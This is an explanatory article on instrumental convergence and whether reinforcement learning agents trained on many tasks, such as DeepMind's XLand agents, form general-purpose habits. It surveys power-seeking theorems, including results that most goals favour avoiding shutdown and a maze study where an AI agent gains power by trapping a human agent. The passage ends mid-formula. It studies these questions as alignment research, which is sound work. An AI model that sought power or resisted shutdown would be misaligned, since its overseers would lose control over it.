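# General-purpose behaviours in reinforcement learning agents trained on many tasks

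## The claim and what would count as evidence for it

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software, called an agent, acts in an environment, often a game, and training makes the actions that earned reward more likely. AlphaZero, from Google's DeepMind laboratory, learned chess, shogi and Go this way, but it had to start from nothing for each game. In 2021 DeepMind trained agents on millions of tasks in XLand, a family of three-dimensional game worlds. Its announcement of the results, *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), lists behaviours that help with many tasks: experimenting, using objects as tools, and switching between ways to succeed.

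Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, argue that an agent trained on enough different tasks might learn whatever behaviours helped in nearly all of them, such as gathering resources. It might then continue those behaviours where they serve no purpose. This argument combines several claims, some of which are much easier to establish than others.

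### Some vocabulary

An agent's policy is the rule that takes it from what it observes to what it does. In modern systems the policy is a neural network, and training changes the network's weights, the numbers that fix its behaviour. Reward is a number that the environment hands out, say 1 for reaching a target. Most agents train to maximise a discounted sum of rewards,

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.82 if it arrives after 20 steps and 0.37 if it arrives after 100. The value of a situation is the discounted reward the agent can expect, on average, from there on. Value is what lets an agent learn useful intermediate steps. A key earns nothing by itself, but in a game full of locked doors, holding one raises the value of the agent's situation.

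The training distribution is the set of tasks used in training and how often each comes up. Its breadth is the number of tasks and the number of ways they differ, such as in goals, layouts, rules and other players. A goal-conditioned agent receives its current goal as part of its input. XLand's agents, for example, read a line of text such as "be near the purple cube". Experimenters can give such an agent a goal for which a habit is useless, which helps them separate its habits from its goal. This is hard to do with an agent that has one fixed goal. In a zero-shot test, the agent attempts a new task with no further training and no practice on it. DeepMind kept some games out of XLand's training for this purpose, including hide and seek and capture the flag.

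### Means that serve almost any end

Someone who moves to an unfamiliar city would do well to get a map, a bank account and a charged phone, whatever they end up doing there. These are convergent means, which help with a wide range of goals, so people or agents with very different goals have reason to seek them.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro brought the idea into discussions of AI. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless explicitly counteracted. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to win chess games against good players. The robot can't win without power, so keeping people away from the plug raises its expected number of wins. Money would pay for chess books and tutors, and extra computing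 power would help it run its algorithms.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the idea more carefully and gave it its usual name, instrumental convergence. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that some instrumental values raise the chance of reaching one's goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists preserving oneself, keeping one's final goals intact, improving one's reasoning and information, improving technology, and acquiring resources.

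Bostrom also objected to the word "drive" because it suggests an urge like hunger. Filling out a tax return is a fairly convergent goal for people today, since it averts trouble that would get in the way of most other plans, but people do it because they foresee that trouble, not because they have a drive to do it. He also noted that convergent means can stop being worth having. An agent with reliable expert advisers, for example, may need little knowledge of its own. Similarly, a sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

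For both writers, the agent works out the means by reasoning from its goal, and it needs no particular training history to do so. Bostrom expects the pattern to become more reliable as agents become more intelligent, because a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise the reasons it has. The claim about broadly trained agents is instead that training puts a tendency to pursue the means into the weights, where it stays, much like the urge that Bostrom warned readers not to imagine.

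### Three reasons to pick up a key

Suppose an agent walks through a building to reach a purple pyramid. Some doors are locked, and the agent picks up one of the keys on the floor. At least three different processes could produce that action.

One possibility is a cached behaviour. Keys usually helped in training, so the agent's weights now link seeing a key to grabbing it, and the agent doesn't work out whether this key helps with this goal. Psychologists have studied the same kind of behaviour in animals for decades. *Motivational control of habits*, a brain-imaging study, uses a definition from earlier work in which habitual actions are "simply triggered by the appropriate stimulus", while the current value of the goal controls goal-directed ones. *Goal-directed, habitual and Pavlovian prosocial behavior* describes a common model of habit that stores a single number for each action and,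 after each outcome, adds a fraction of the prediction error, which is the actual result minus the expected one. Using the stored value takes little computation, but correcting it is slow. If grabbing a key has a stored value of 1, keys suddenly become worthless, and the fraction is a tenth, the stored value falls to 0.9 after one disappointment and takes seven to drop below a half.

Another possibility is that the agent plans. It takes the key because it predicts that the pyramid is behind this door, that the door won't open without a key, and that this key fits. Planning takes more computation, but a planner can use new information about the world at once, without first experiencing the consequences. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, a study of how people and animals mix the two strategies, describes this trade-off.

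The agent may instead be doing task inference, taking the key to find out what keys do in this game. Suppose the key opens the red door in half of all games and the blue door in the other half, and there is time to try only one door. An agent that guesses succeeds half the time, while one that first tries the key on a small red lock nearby always succeeds. Bostrom gives the standard measure of the value of such a test, which is the expected result of the best decision with the information minus the expected result of the best decision without it. Here that is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, less any loss from the delay. If both doors are already open, the test has no value because the information doesn't change any decision.

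In a level where the key is needed, all three agents look alike. They come apart elsewhere:

| Situation | Cached behaviour | Planning | Task inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A locked door blocks the way to the pyramid | takes the key | takes the key | takes the key and tries it |
| Every door visibly stands open | takes the key | walks past | walks past |
| The rules are unfamiliar, and over several attempts the key does nothing | takes it every time | depends on what it predicts the key will do | takes it at first, then stops |

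The type of training does not reveal which of these is going on. Model-free training gives an agent no explicit model of its world to plan with, but the agent may still do more than follow habits. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, point out that a single network could learn to represent outcomes, predictions and plans implicitly in its weights and activations, and they treat the extent to which existing networks do so as an open question. The categories can also nest. A network might store "when nothing looks familiar, try things" as a habit, and the trying would still be task inference if the agent acts on what it finds.

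### The strongest version, and who holds it

The strongest version of the claim is that reinforcement learning on a broad enough range of tasks makes agents learn convergent means as standing habits, or even as ends in themselves, because these means earned reward on almost every task. It also holds that the agents then pursue them in new situations whether or not they help, and that training on a wider range of tasks strengthens the effect.

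*AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) comes closest to stating the claim. In it, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo considers what goals a hypothetical future system named Agent-3 might end up with, and one of his candidates is convergent goals held as final goals. Learning important things is often useful, so the system might develop a curiosity drive. Accumulating resources is often useful, so it might develop a drive to accumulate. Highly repetitive situations are often traps, so something like boredom might emerge. He presents this as one hypothesis among six and gives two reasons to doubt it. The goals the developers intended would also have earned high reward in training, so it is unclear why the system would not learn those instead. Convergent goals are also a rather specific subset of everything that correlates with reward. Kokotajlo put 50% on proxies or convergent goals featuring prominently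 in Agent-3's behaviour, where a proxy is any goal that earned nearly the same reward as the intended one in training but diverges from it elsewhere. His two fellow forecasters gave 80% and 50%. These figures cover proxies of every kind, so the probability for convergent goals alone can be no higher.

Ngo and colleagues make a narrower claim than the one readers sometimes attribute to them too. They say that, other things equal, a network is more likely to learn goals that correlate with reward more consistently. Training on a wider range of tasks would, they say, reduce many spurious correlations, which are features of the training tasks that happen to accompany reward but aren't what the designers wanted. Some might remain, such as resource acquisition, which many real-world tasks require. This "could lead to the goal of acquiring resources being consistently reinforced", much as humans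 evolved a desire for social approval because it once correlated with reproductive success. They add in an endnote that the overlap with Bostrom's list is no coincidence, since whatever contributes to reward on many training tasks will probably be useful after training for roughly the same reasons.

In their account, breadth mostly helps, because it removes accidental proxies and leaves the few that hold nearly everywhere. The passage is a conjecture about advanced systems that learn first from large bodies of data and then from human feedback on many computer tasks. It is not based on experiments with game-playing agents, and they cite XLand only in their introduction, as an example of progress in generalising across tasks. By their definition, a network has a goal when it consistently chooses actions by predicting whether they will lead to some favoured outcome. Pursuing a proxy in this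 sense means planning towards the wrong target, which is different from acting on reflex. If someone blocks the usual path to a useless key, a reflex should fail, while an agent that values keys for their own sake should find another way round. In both cases, the agent would be keeping up a behaviour that no longer serves its original purpose.

The mechanism is plausible because a habit that is almost always right loses little reward. Suppose an agent needs a key in 90% of levels, reaching the pyramid takes 25 steps with the detour for the key and 20 without, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. An agent that never takes the key earns 0.08 on average, one that always takes it earns 0.778, and one that checks first and takes it only when a door requires it earns 0.782. Training therefore gives the agent a strong incentive to take keys, but checking first adds only about half a percent to its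 reward. Ngo and colleagues similarly argue that the correlation need not be perfect for training to reinforce the goal, and that a network might learn the goal plus a few narrow exceptions. By the same arithmetic, caching is less plausible where the useless detour is long, common or dangerous.

### Four claims in one

The strong version breaks into four claims, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the next.

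1. General behaviours appear: the agents do things that help across many tasks, including tasks outside their training.
2. These behaviours are convergent means in the sense of Omohundro and Bostrom.
3. The agents have cached them, so that they persist where they do not help.
4. Breadth of training is the cause.

The claim requires agents to show general behaviours in zero-shot tests on tasks that differ in kind from the training tasks, and often enough to rule out luck. Counts over many attempts are therefore better evidence than striking videos. DeepMind conceded that the behaviours often look accidental, though they occur consistently. Behaviours that vanish after a modest change in the task would count against the claim. Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher writing in a personal capacity in the Alignment Newsletter, predicted that XLand's agents would fail on goals outside the simple language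 used to express goals in training, such as "move all the pyramids near each other", and would not work in other environments at all. He thought they had learned general strategies for a specific class of games, not general strategies for problem solving.

Whether a behaviour is a convergent means depends on the whole range of goals, including ones the agent never had. Evidence for it would show that having the thing in question (information, a tool, a choice of routes) raises the reward an agent could earn for most goals that the environment allows. Several theorems make this notion precise. A behaviour that earns reward only because of some quirk of the training levels fails this test, however persistent it is. Kokotajlo describes a small network that learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese always lay towards the top right. When the experimenters put the cheese somewhere else,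 the agent walked past it to the top-right corner. The behaviour persisted after it stopped being useful, but reaching the top-right corner would not help with most goals.

Testing for caching requires a situation in which the means is useless or sets the agent back, and animal research has a good template. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* trained mice to press a lever for a flavoured liquid food. It let them fill up on that flavour before some tests and on a different one before others, then counted presses that earned nothing. Mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the flavour the lever used to deliver, a sign that they were acting for the outcome. A habit would have continued regardless. An equivalent test for an artificial agent would freeze its weights to prevent new learning and place it in levels where the key opens nothing and lies well off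 the route. If the agent kept grabbing the key, that would support caching. If it left the key alone, or took it once, found that it did nothing and ignored it from then on, that would count against caching.

This test has two confounds. First, the agent may be unable to tell useless keys from useful ones, in which case picking up both is reasonable, so the experimenter needs separate evidence that it can. Second, an agent that plans with a wrong model of the rules will also pick up useless keys. Behaviour alone may not distinguish a wrong prediction from a habit, so the experimenter also has to look inside the network.

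Showing that breadth is the cause requires training runs that differ only in breadth, with the same network, learning method and amount of experience, and preferably several levels of breadth. A tendency that grows with breadth would support the claim, and one that is just as strong in a narrowly trained agent would count against it. Comparisons between separate projects cannot isolate the effect of breadth. Shah credits diversity for XLand's zero-shot success and points to an earlier hide-and-seek project, with less variety in its goals and worlds, whose agents could not adapt quickly to new tasks. This contrast fits his view, but the two projects also used different games and trained their agents differently.

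It also matters which features of the tasks vary. Shah's rule of thumb, which he calls just a first-order effect, is that an agent copes with a new value of some feature only if that feature varied in training. Suppose the feature is whether keys are useful. If a million levels differ in layout, colour and goal but a key helps in all of them, the agent can't learn when to ignore one, and this kind of breadth should preserve or strengthen its habit of collecting keys. If a fair share of the levels contain useless keys, broad training teaches the agent to check whether a key is useful, which removes the habit.

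## Theory: why many different goals favour the same means

Omohundro and Bostrom argued from examples such as money and a power supply. A proof requires a definition of "most goals" and a way to measure how useful a situation is without fixing the goal. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) provides both. It uses Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model behind reinforcement learning, which consist of states, actions, and the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another. A reward function gives every state a number and represents a possible goal. A policy is optimal for a reward function if no other policy earns more discounted reward.

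### A door and a hub

Suppose an agent must choose between a door and a hub that are equally far away, and can't turn back. The door leads to one outcome, and the hub leads to a choice of three others. In each task, each outcome's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the agent knows all four rewards when it sets out.

The highest of n such numbers averages n/(n + 1), so a single number averages 0.5, the highest of three averages 0.75, and the highest of four averages 0.80. Each outcome is equally likely to be the best, so the best one lies behind the hub in three tasks out of four.

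| What the agent does | Average reward | Takes the better route in |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the door | 0.50 | 1/4 of tasks |
| Always goes to the hub, then picks an exit by goal | 0.75 | 3/4 of tasks |
| Chooses between door and hub by goal too | 0.80 | all tasks |

An agent that always goes to the hub loses only 0.05 on average, because it loses 0.2 in the quarter of tasks where the best outcome is behind the door and nothing in the rest. Going to the hub is a convergent means here because it helps with most goals, though not all.

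### Measuring the advantage

Turner and colleagues measure this kind of advantage with a quantity they call POWER. For a state s and a discount factor γ,

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R is a reward function, V\*(s, γ) is the value of s to an agent that acts optimally for R, and E is the average over a distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the starting state, because the agent has no control over it. The fraction stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. An agent that steps to an outcome worth r and stays there forever collects γr + γ²r + …, which adds up to γr/(1 − γ), and multiplying by the fraction gives r. The hub therefore has a POWER of 0.75, the average of the best of three rewards. The spot just inside the door, with one place to go, has a POWER of 0.5.

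These figures depend on the distribution. If every goal rewarded only the outcome behind the door, the door would have more POWER than the hub. Turner and colleagues avoid this dependence by considering every way to rearrange a given set of rewards. For example, the rewards 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 orders. The largest reward, 0.9, is behind the door in 6 of them and behind the hub in the other 18. Any four different numbers give the same split.

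The general proof works by swapping rewards. Whenever the door is the better route, swapping its reward with that of a hub exit makes the hub better. Different door-favouring arrangements always become different hub-favouring ones, so at least as many arrangements favour the hub as favour the door. The theorem covers any choice in which the possibilities after one action include a relabelled copy of the possibilities after another, as long as the agent has no other way into either region. For every reward function, at least as many rearrangements then favour the action with more possibilities as favour the other.

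For agents that maximise only their long-run average reward, a weaker condition is enough, namely that one route leads to more possible long-run outcomes than the other. In Pac-Man, walking into a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of outcomes open. Most reward functions therefore favour avoiding the ghost, even though most of them are nothing like the game's real score.

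Distance can reverse the result for agents that discount. If the hub is k steps further away than the door, discounting multiplies its rewards by γᵏ relative to the door's, and the hub is the better route in only 0.75γᵏ of tasks. With γ = 0.99, 20 extra steps lower the share from 75% to 61%, and with 41 or more, the door is better in most tasks. Turner and colleagues also describe an environment in which the route with more POWER is the worse choice for most reward functions. This can happen because POWER is an average, so large gains for a few goals can outweigh small losses for many.

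### From optimal agents to trained ones

Trained agents are rarely optimal, so Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, replace optimality with a condition they call retargetability. It applies to any procedure that turns a setting into a decision, such as a whole training run that starts from a reward function. Suppose that whenever a setting leads to A, n different rearrangements of it would lead to B, and that these rearranged settings never coincide. Then, among all rearrangements of any setting, at least n times as many lead to B as to A. For the door and the hub, n is 3.

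In their version of Pac-Man, the player either dies or survives to eat a cherry or an apple. Utilities of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. Two put the 10 on death and four put it on a fruit, so a perfect maximiser survives in four of the six cases. Survival is also favoured by a procedure that picks an outcome at random, and by one that reads a number from 1 to 6 and heads for the ghost only on a 1, but not by one that always heads for the ghost.

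The count also depends on whether rewards depend on actions or outcomes. At the start of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has five possible actions, one of which is climbing down a ladder. If rewards are based only on the first action, at least four times as many reward functions favour some other action as favour climbing down. If rewards are instead based on what the player eventually reaches, and climbing down is the only way to survive, most reward functions favour climbing down.

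Retargetability also depends on the training algorithm. Turner and Tadepalli note that DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, can't get out of the game's first room under any reward function of the kind they consider, so changing the reward can't retarget it to the rooms beyond. They expect better algorithms to be more retargetable, because a good algorithm can learn many different tasks.

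Neither theorem accounts for how training shapes an agent's goals. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, start from the set of all reward functions that fit what the agent did in training. In the game CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit. These goals differ only in the rewards they assign to states the agent never visited, so swapping rewards among unvisited states produces another goal that fits the training equally well.

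The agent may reach an unfamiliar state where one action shuts it down. It receives the reward for shutdown only once, but if it can keep returning to a place, it receives the reward there on each visit. If γ is high enough for the repeat visits to add up, shutdown is the best choice only under goals that give it a higher reward than any such place. Swapping the shutdown reward with the reward at one of these places gives a goal under which shutdown is no longer best. With n such places, at least n out of every n + 1 goals in the set lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

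Krakovna and Kramar make the simplifying assumptions that the agent learns a goal, training picks that goal at random from the set, there are finitely many states and actions, no reward is negative, γ is high, and the agent can't get from the new state to any state it saw in training. The assumption that the goal is picked at random is the most doubtful. The condition about unreachable states matters most for broad training, because an agent that trains on more tasks visits more states. That leaves fewer rewards that can be swapped and fewer situations to which the theorem applies. If anything, broad training weakens this particular argument.

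### The gap between the theorems and the claim

All three results compare separate decision-makers, one for each goal or training run, whereas the claim about broad training concerns a single network trained on all the goals. In the hub example, the theorem on optimal policies describes the last row of the table. An agent that chooses by goal goes to the hub in 75% of tasks and takes the door in the other 25%. An agent with a cached habit goes to the hub every time, even when its goal is behind the door. The theorems neither predict this behaviour nor rule it out. An agent that never takes the door trivially meets the retargetability condition, because it has no door choices to rearrange.

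As with the detour for the key, training does little to correct a habit that loses little. With n exits at the hub, always going there loses 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)) on average, which is 0.05 with three exits, 0.009 with nine, and about 0.0001 with 99. Other theorems deal with how rare the corrective levels can be before training stops correcting a habit. But the exception may be easy to learn, because the agent already has to read its goal to pick an exit, and reading it one step earlier may not take much more. There is also an argument that diverse tasks favour learned search, which would weigh against caching.

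Going to the hub doesn't prove that an agent was trained on many goals, because an agent trained on a single goal also learns to go there if the reward lies behind the hub. With random rewards, this happens to three out of four single-goal agents. Given new goals, such an agent still goes to the hub but takes the exit it learned, for an average reward of 0.5. An agent that always goes to the hub but chooses its exit to suit the goal averages 0.75.

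### POWER in small mazes

Edouard Harris calculated POWER for agents that move around small grids, with the reward for each cell drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. In one maze, an agent with γ = 0.01, which gives almost no weight to rewards beyond its next step, had the most POWER at junctions and the least at dead ends. The formula from the hub example explains this pattern. At a dead end, the agent can choose between two cells, by staying or leaving, so its POWER is about 2/3. In a corridor it can choose among three cells, for a POWER of about 3/4, and at a three-way junction among four, for about 4/5. With γ = 0.99, POWER was concentrated in a few cells near the centre of the maze, from which the agent could reach every other cell fairly quickly. Which places are convergent means therefore depends on how far ahead the agent looks.

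Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, then put two agents in a maze with 31 open cells. One agent represented a human and learned the optimal policy for each of its reward functions as if it were alone. Harris and Suo froze its behaviour, and the other agent, which represented a powerful AI, learned the best response. The two agents' rewards were unrelated. Harris and Suo calculated each agent's POWER for every combination of positions, then the correlation between the two. A negative correlation means that positions that are good for one agent's prospects tend to be bad for the other's.

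| Discount factor | Agents may share a cell | Agents may not share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The correlation was negative in all four cases, even though the goals were unrelated. Banning the agents from sharing a cell made short-sighted agents less opposed, because standing next to each other limited both agents' options, so both did better apart. The ban made far-sighted agents more opposed. The AI agent's POWER was highest where it could trap the human agent in a dead-end corridor. This advantage appeared fairly abruptly as γ rose above about 0.9.

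Harris calls the results "direct experimental evidence for the instrumental convergence thesis". They are good evidence about which positions are useful to optimal agents. But the method solves for a separate optimal policy for each reward function, so, like the theorems, it doesn't show whether a single network that has to handle many goals would form general-purpose habits.

In a reply to a reader, Harris suggests that an agent with a fixed goal would first accumulate POWER and then use it up, ending with none. Similarly, an agent at the hub has to give up two exits to use the third. An agent that valued open options for their own sake would stay at the hub and earn no reward. So if training did turn a convergent means into an end, the agent could behave quite differently from one that had only learned a habit of passing through the hub.

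### Useful is not the same as pursued

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad separates two claims that Bostrom's definition combines. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things would help achieve a wide range of goals, and Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things. Thorstad points out that money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He mainly argues against the much stronger claim that AI systems would seek enough power to disempower humanity, but some of his objections are also relevant to milder claims about keys and hubs.

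The bank example is less persuasive for an agent in a game, which usually has no objection to picking up a key. For agents that might have such objections, Christian Tarsney, whose theory of power appears below, replies that someone who knows nothing about an agent's preferences has no more reason to expect it to dislike power than to like it. More powerful options would then still be favoured on balance, although he says the question needs a paper of its own.

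Thorstad also objects that the theorems prove too little. They show that most goals favour keeping options open, for example by avoiding shutdown. He argues that this doesn't imply an agent would take resources from others, since it could equally well keep its options open in order to save the whales. He is right about what was proved, because Turner and colleagues present resource accumulation as a conjecture. The maze results give the conjecture some support, because when one agent had more options, the other tended to have fewer. The support is limited because the maze is a tiny world and its "human" never adapts to the AI.

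Thorstad's most interesting objection concerns shutdown, which many models represent as a single state that the agent can't leave. He replaces it with Dreamland, a large network of states, each one step from all the others and with no way out, in which the agent does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going in. Perhaps agents would go in, in which case shutdown avoidance has an easy fix. Or perhaps a sophisticated agent would notice that the states are much the same and value them alike, but then we can infer little about shutdown from the number of states either.

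The hub example has the same weakness. If the three outcomes behind the hub were copies that always gave the same reward, the hub would be the better route in only half of the tasks. The best reply is to accept this and count only the differences between outcomes that affect reward. Shutdown is one outcome, while an agent that keeps running can reach many outcomes that differ in this way. But the result then depends on knowing which differences matter, so it no longer holds for arbitrary goals. This is a minor limitation for agents in a designed game, because the designers wrote the goals and can check which differences matter.

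Finally, Thorstad argues that facts about rearranged rewards tell us little about any actual agent, which maximises its own rewards. They would be a reason to worry only if the agent could easily have ended up with the rearranged rewards instead, and he doubts this for agents that can learn values and that train in reasonably well-chosen environments. He uses himself as an example. He helps an old lady across the street instead of robbing her, and adding blackmail and murder to his options doesn't make him more likely to do any of them.

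Krakovna and Kramar answer part of this objection by allowing only rearrangements that training can't rule out, but they still assume that training chooses among the remaining goals at random, which Thorstad doubts. Training on many tasks allows a better answer because the designers actually give one network the rearranged goals, with the reward in a different place each time. They can then count how many of those goals a given means serves. This can establish that the hub is a convergent means in that environment, but not whether the network still goes to the hub when the best outcome is behind the door.

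Thorstad expects broader training to do the opposite of what the strong claim predicts. He accepts that a simple agent can come to collect keys for their own sake, but argues that such errors become rarer as systems grow more capable and train in a wider range of environments. His evidence is that a language model can explain why hoarding keys would be a mistake, but this doesn't guarantee that an agent would avoid the mistake.

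### Power as a range of possible results

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, rebuilds the theory without assuming that agents maximise discounted rewards. His agents move through a decision tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of finitely many outcomes, and they choose whatever gives the highest expected utility. He draws each agent's utility function at random to represent ignorance about its goal. The draw favours no outcome in advance, gives every region of possible utility functions some probability, and excludes agents that are indifferent to everything. An agent's power at any point is the set of probability distributions over outcomes that it could still bring about.

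Tarsney defines four ways in which one position can be more powerful than another, two of which need no rearranging of outcomes:

- One position offers everything the other does and something more. A random agent is then more likely to choose the better position, though not certain to, since the extra possibilities may be worth nothing to it.
- One position extends the other's possibilities in every direction, as extra money or computing power might. A random agent then chooses it with probability 1.

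Two looser versions allow relabelled copies of outcomes, as the permutation theorems do, and support weaker conclusions. The stricter versions avoid the Dreamland objection, because Dreamland doesn't offer what the rest of the world offers, however many states it has.

The definitions also cover information. An agent that gains information without giving anything up can always ignore it and act as it would have anyway, so the information never reduces its options. By this argument, trying things out is a convergent means whenever the agent gives up nothing and takes no risk by doing so.

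Tarsney argues that his results also bear on behaviour when power has a downside, since an agent will accept some small risk of a bad outcome to reach a position that extends its possibilities in every direction. This is his reply to the possible objection that the results are trivial. He quotes the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who warned about a similar definition that if power means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without downsides, then of course it is useful.

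A more serious limitation, which Tarsney points out, is that most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so neither strict definition ranks them. He also proves that no complete ranking could work for every kind of goal. Suppose that, of ten outcomes, one position lets the agent rule out any one and leaves the other nine equally likely. Another lets it make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the rest. An agent that likes every outcome except one mainly needs to avoid that outcome, and it gets an expected utility of 1 from the first position and 0.92 from the second. An agent that likes only one outcome needs help reaching it, and it gets 0.11 from the first position and 0.25 from the second.

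So the number of goals a broadly trained agent is trained on doesn't determine which means are worth learning. A million tasks of the form "don't let the other player see you" and a million of the form "find the one gold sphere" may be equally broad and still favour different means.

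## XLand: the tasks, the training and the scores

XLand supports the claim about broad training only to the extent that its tasks were broad and nothing else in the training explains the agents' behaviour. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) gives enough detail to check both.

### Worlds, games and co-players

An XLand task combines a world, a game and a set of co-players.

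Each world is a walled arena with floors at several heights connected by ramps. A program builds the terrain tile by tile, then scatters loose cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in black, purple and yellow. A nine-by-nine-tile arena can have more than 10¹⁶ different terrains. Each player carries one of two gadgets. The freeze gadget holds an object still for five seconds. The tagging gadget removes an object or a player for three seconds, then returns it to where it started.

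The game gives each player a goal, which consists of simple conditions. A condition says that one thing is near, on, seeing or holding another, or that it is not. "Near", for example, means within a metre. A goal has up to three goal options, each with up to three conditions, and the player succeeds whenever every condition in at least one option is true. One of the examples Stooke and colleagues give uses four conditions:

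- A: the player holds a purple sphere
- B: the player is near a yellow sphere
- C: the player sees an opponent
- D: that opponent is not holding the yellow sphere

The goal is (A and B) or (B and C and D). Each condition counts as 1 when true and 0 when false, so the reward at any step is

r = max[min(A, B), min(B, C, D)] = min(A·B + B·C·D, 1)

Suppose the player is standing beside the yellow sphere, an opponent is in view, and both are empty-handed. Then A is 0 and the rest are 1, so the reward is 1. If the opponent grabs the yellow sphere, D drops to 0, and the reward also drops to 0 unless the player picks up a purple sphere while staying near the yellow one. Satisfying both options still gives a reward of only 1.

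With about 200 conditions to draw on, this scheme allows more than 10¹⁸ different goals, but the goals have a lot in common. Stooke and colleagues list 212 conditions, leaving out negations, and 126 of them concern where an object is relative to another object or to a coloured floor. An agent usually changes those by moving something. Another nine require the agent to hold an object. So moving objects around is a convergent means in XLand because of how the designers wrote the goals. No goal mentions slabs, so an agent gains from picking one up only if it helps with something else.

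Co-players are the last part of a task, after the world and the game. They have their own goals, and they may stand still, act at random, or be agents from earlier in the project. If a co-player takes the purple sphere, the best plan may be to go for the yellow one, so the same world and game can call for different behaviour depending on the co-players.

### What stays the same

All XLand tasks share the same controls, physics, two gadgets and language for goals. By Rohin Shah's rule of thumb about features that never varied in training, we should expect agents to fail when these change.

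The training worlds also have no traps, because the generator keeps only terrain where a player can get from any part of the playable area to any other. An agent therefore never loses options by walking somewhere. Avoiding places one can't leave is about the clearest convergent means in the theory, and agents got no practice at it in XLand's training.

### A goal without a score

An episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes at normal speed, and the agent receives a reward of 1 for every step on which its goal is true. Its inputs are a small colour image from its own viewpoint, its acceleration, the force on anything it holds, its last action and its goal. DeepMind presents the goals as sentences, but the network receives them as a table of conditions and options. The agent does not see the other players' goals.

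The agent doesn't see its reward either. Training uses the reward to adjust the weights, but the agent has to judge from the image whether it has succeeded, so it can't move objects around until the reward changes and then stop.

XLand poses a different problem from XLand-MiniGrid, an open two-dimensional imitation that researchers still use. *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes XLand-MiniGrid's tasks as a hidden goal plus hidden rules by which objects turn into other objects. The agent isn't told the goal or the rules in advance and gets a single reward at the end if it succeeds, so it has to infer the task from the start. An XLand agent already knows its goal and mostly has to find out where things are, what the other players are doing, and whether an arrangement of objects meets the goal.

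The discount factor was 0.99, so a reward a minute away counted for about 1% as much as an immediate one, and the agents had little reason to learn behaviours that take that long to produce a reward.

### Training on tasks of the right difficulty

At the core of the training is ordinary model-free reinforcement learning. An untrained agent placed in a random XLand task will usually earn nothing whatever it does, and then it has nothing to learn from. Dynamic task generation deals with this by screening tasks. Before training on a candidate task, the agent plays it ten times, and so does a player that acts at random. The task has to pass three tests:

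1. It isn't too easy. The agent must rarely score above a certain mark, for example never above 450 of the possible 900 in its ten tries.
2. It isn't too hard. The agent must usually beat the random player by some margin, for example by at least 2 points in all ten tries.
3. Luck isn't enough. The random player's average must stay below a threshold, for example 5 points.

The right thresholds probably change as the agent improves, so a second process, population-based training, adjusts them. It trains several agents in parallel, each with its own thresholds and learning rate. Every 100 million steps, it checks for a pair of agents where one is clearly better. It then replaces the worse agent with a copy of the better one, including its thresholds, and randomly changes some of the settings.

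Raw scores are hard to compare across games, because 300 points may be excellent in one game and poor in another. Stooke and colleagues therefore divide an agent's score on each game by the best score that any mixture of the known players can guarantee. They then sort these normalised scores from worst to best. The 10th percentile is the score that the agent reaches or beats in 90% of games. From the third generation on, an agent had to be at least as good at the 10th, 20th and 50th percentiles to replace another. An agent that excels at 45% of games and scores nothing in the rest scores zero at all three percentiles, so this rule selects for agents that do passably in almost every game.

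The whole process ran five times. Each generation after the first began with new networks, which spent their first 4 billion steps partly imitating the best agent of the previous generation, a technique known as distillation. That agent also joined the pool of co-players. The imitation applied only on steps where the new agent wasn't earning reward, so new agents mostly learned how the teacher behaved when it had not yet succeeded.

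XLand's agents learned without any human play. SIMA 2, DeepMind's later agent for three-dimensional worlds, learned first from human demonstrations (Google DeepMind, 2025), so it could have copied its general habits from people. This makes XLand's agents the better test of what reinforcement learning does by itself.

### Paying agents to change things

The first two generations trained on a different reward, because plain reward discouraged agents from touching anything. If the goal is that the yellow cube is not near the purple cube, and this is true at the start, the agent already earns 1 per step and can only lose reward by moving the cubes. Because the agent doesn't see its reward, it can't always tell this situation from one in which it is earning nothing and should act. Leaving things alone is then often safer, but an agent that does so doesn't learn how to change them.

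Self reward-play pays the agent for changes instead:

r′ₜ = |rₜ − rₜ₋₁|

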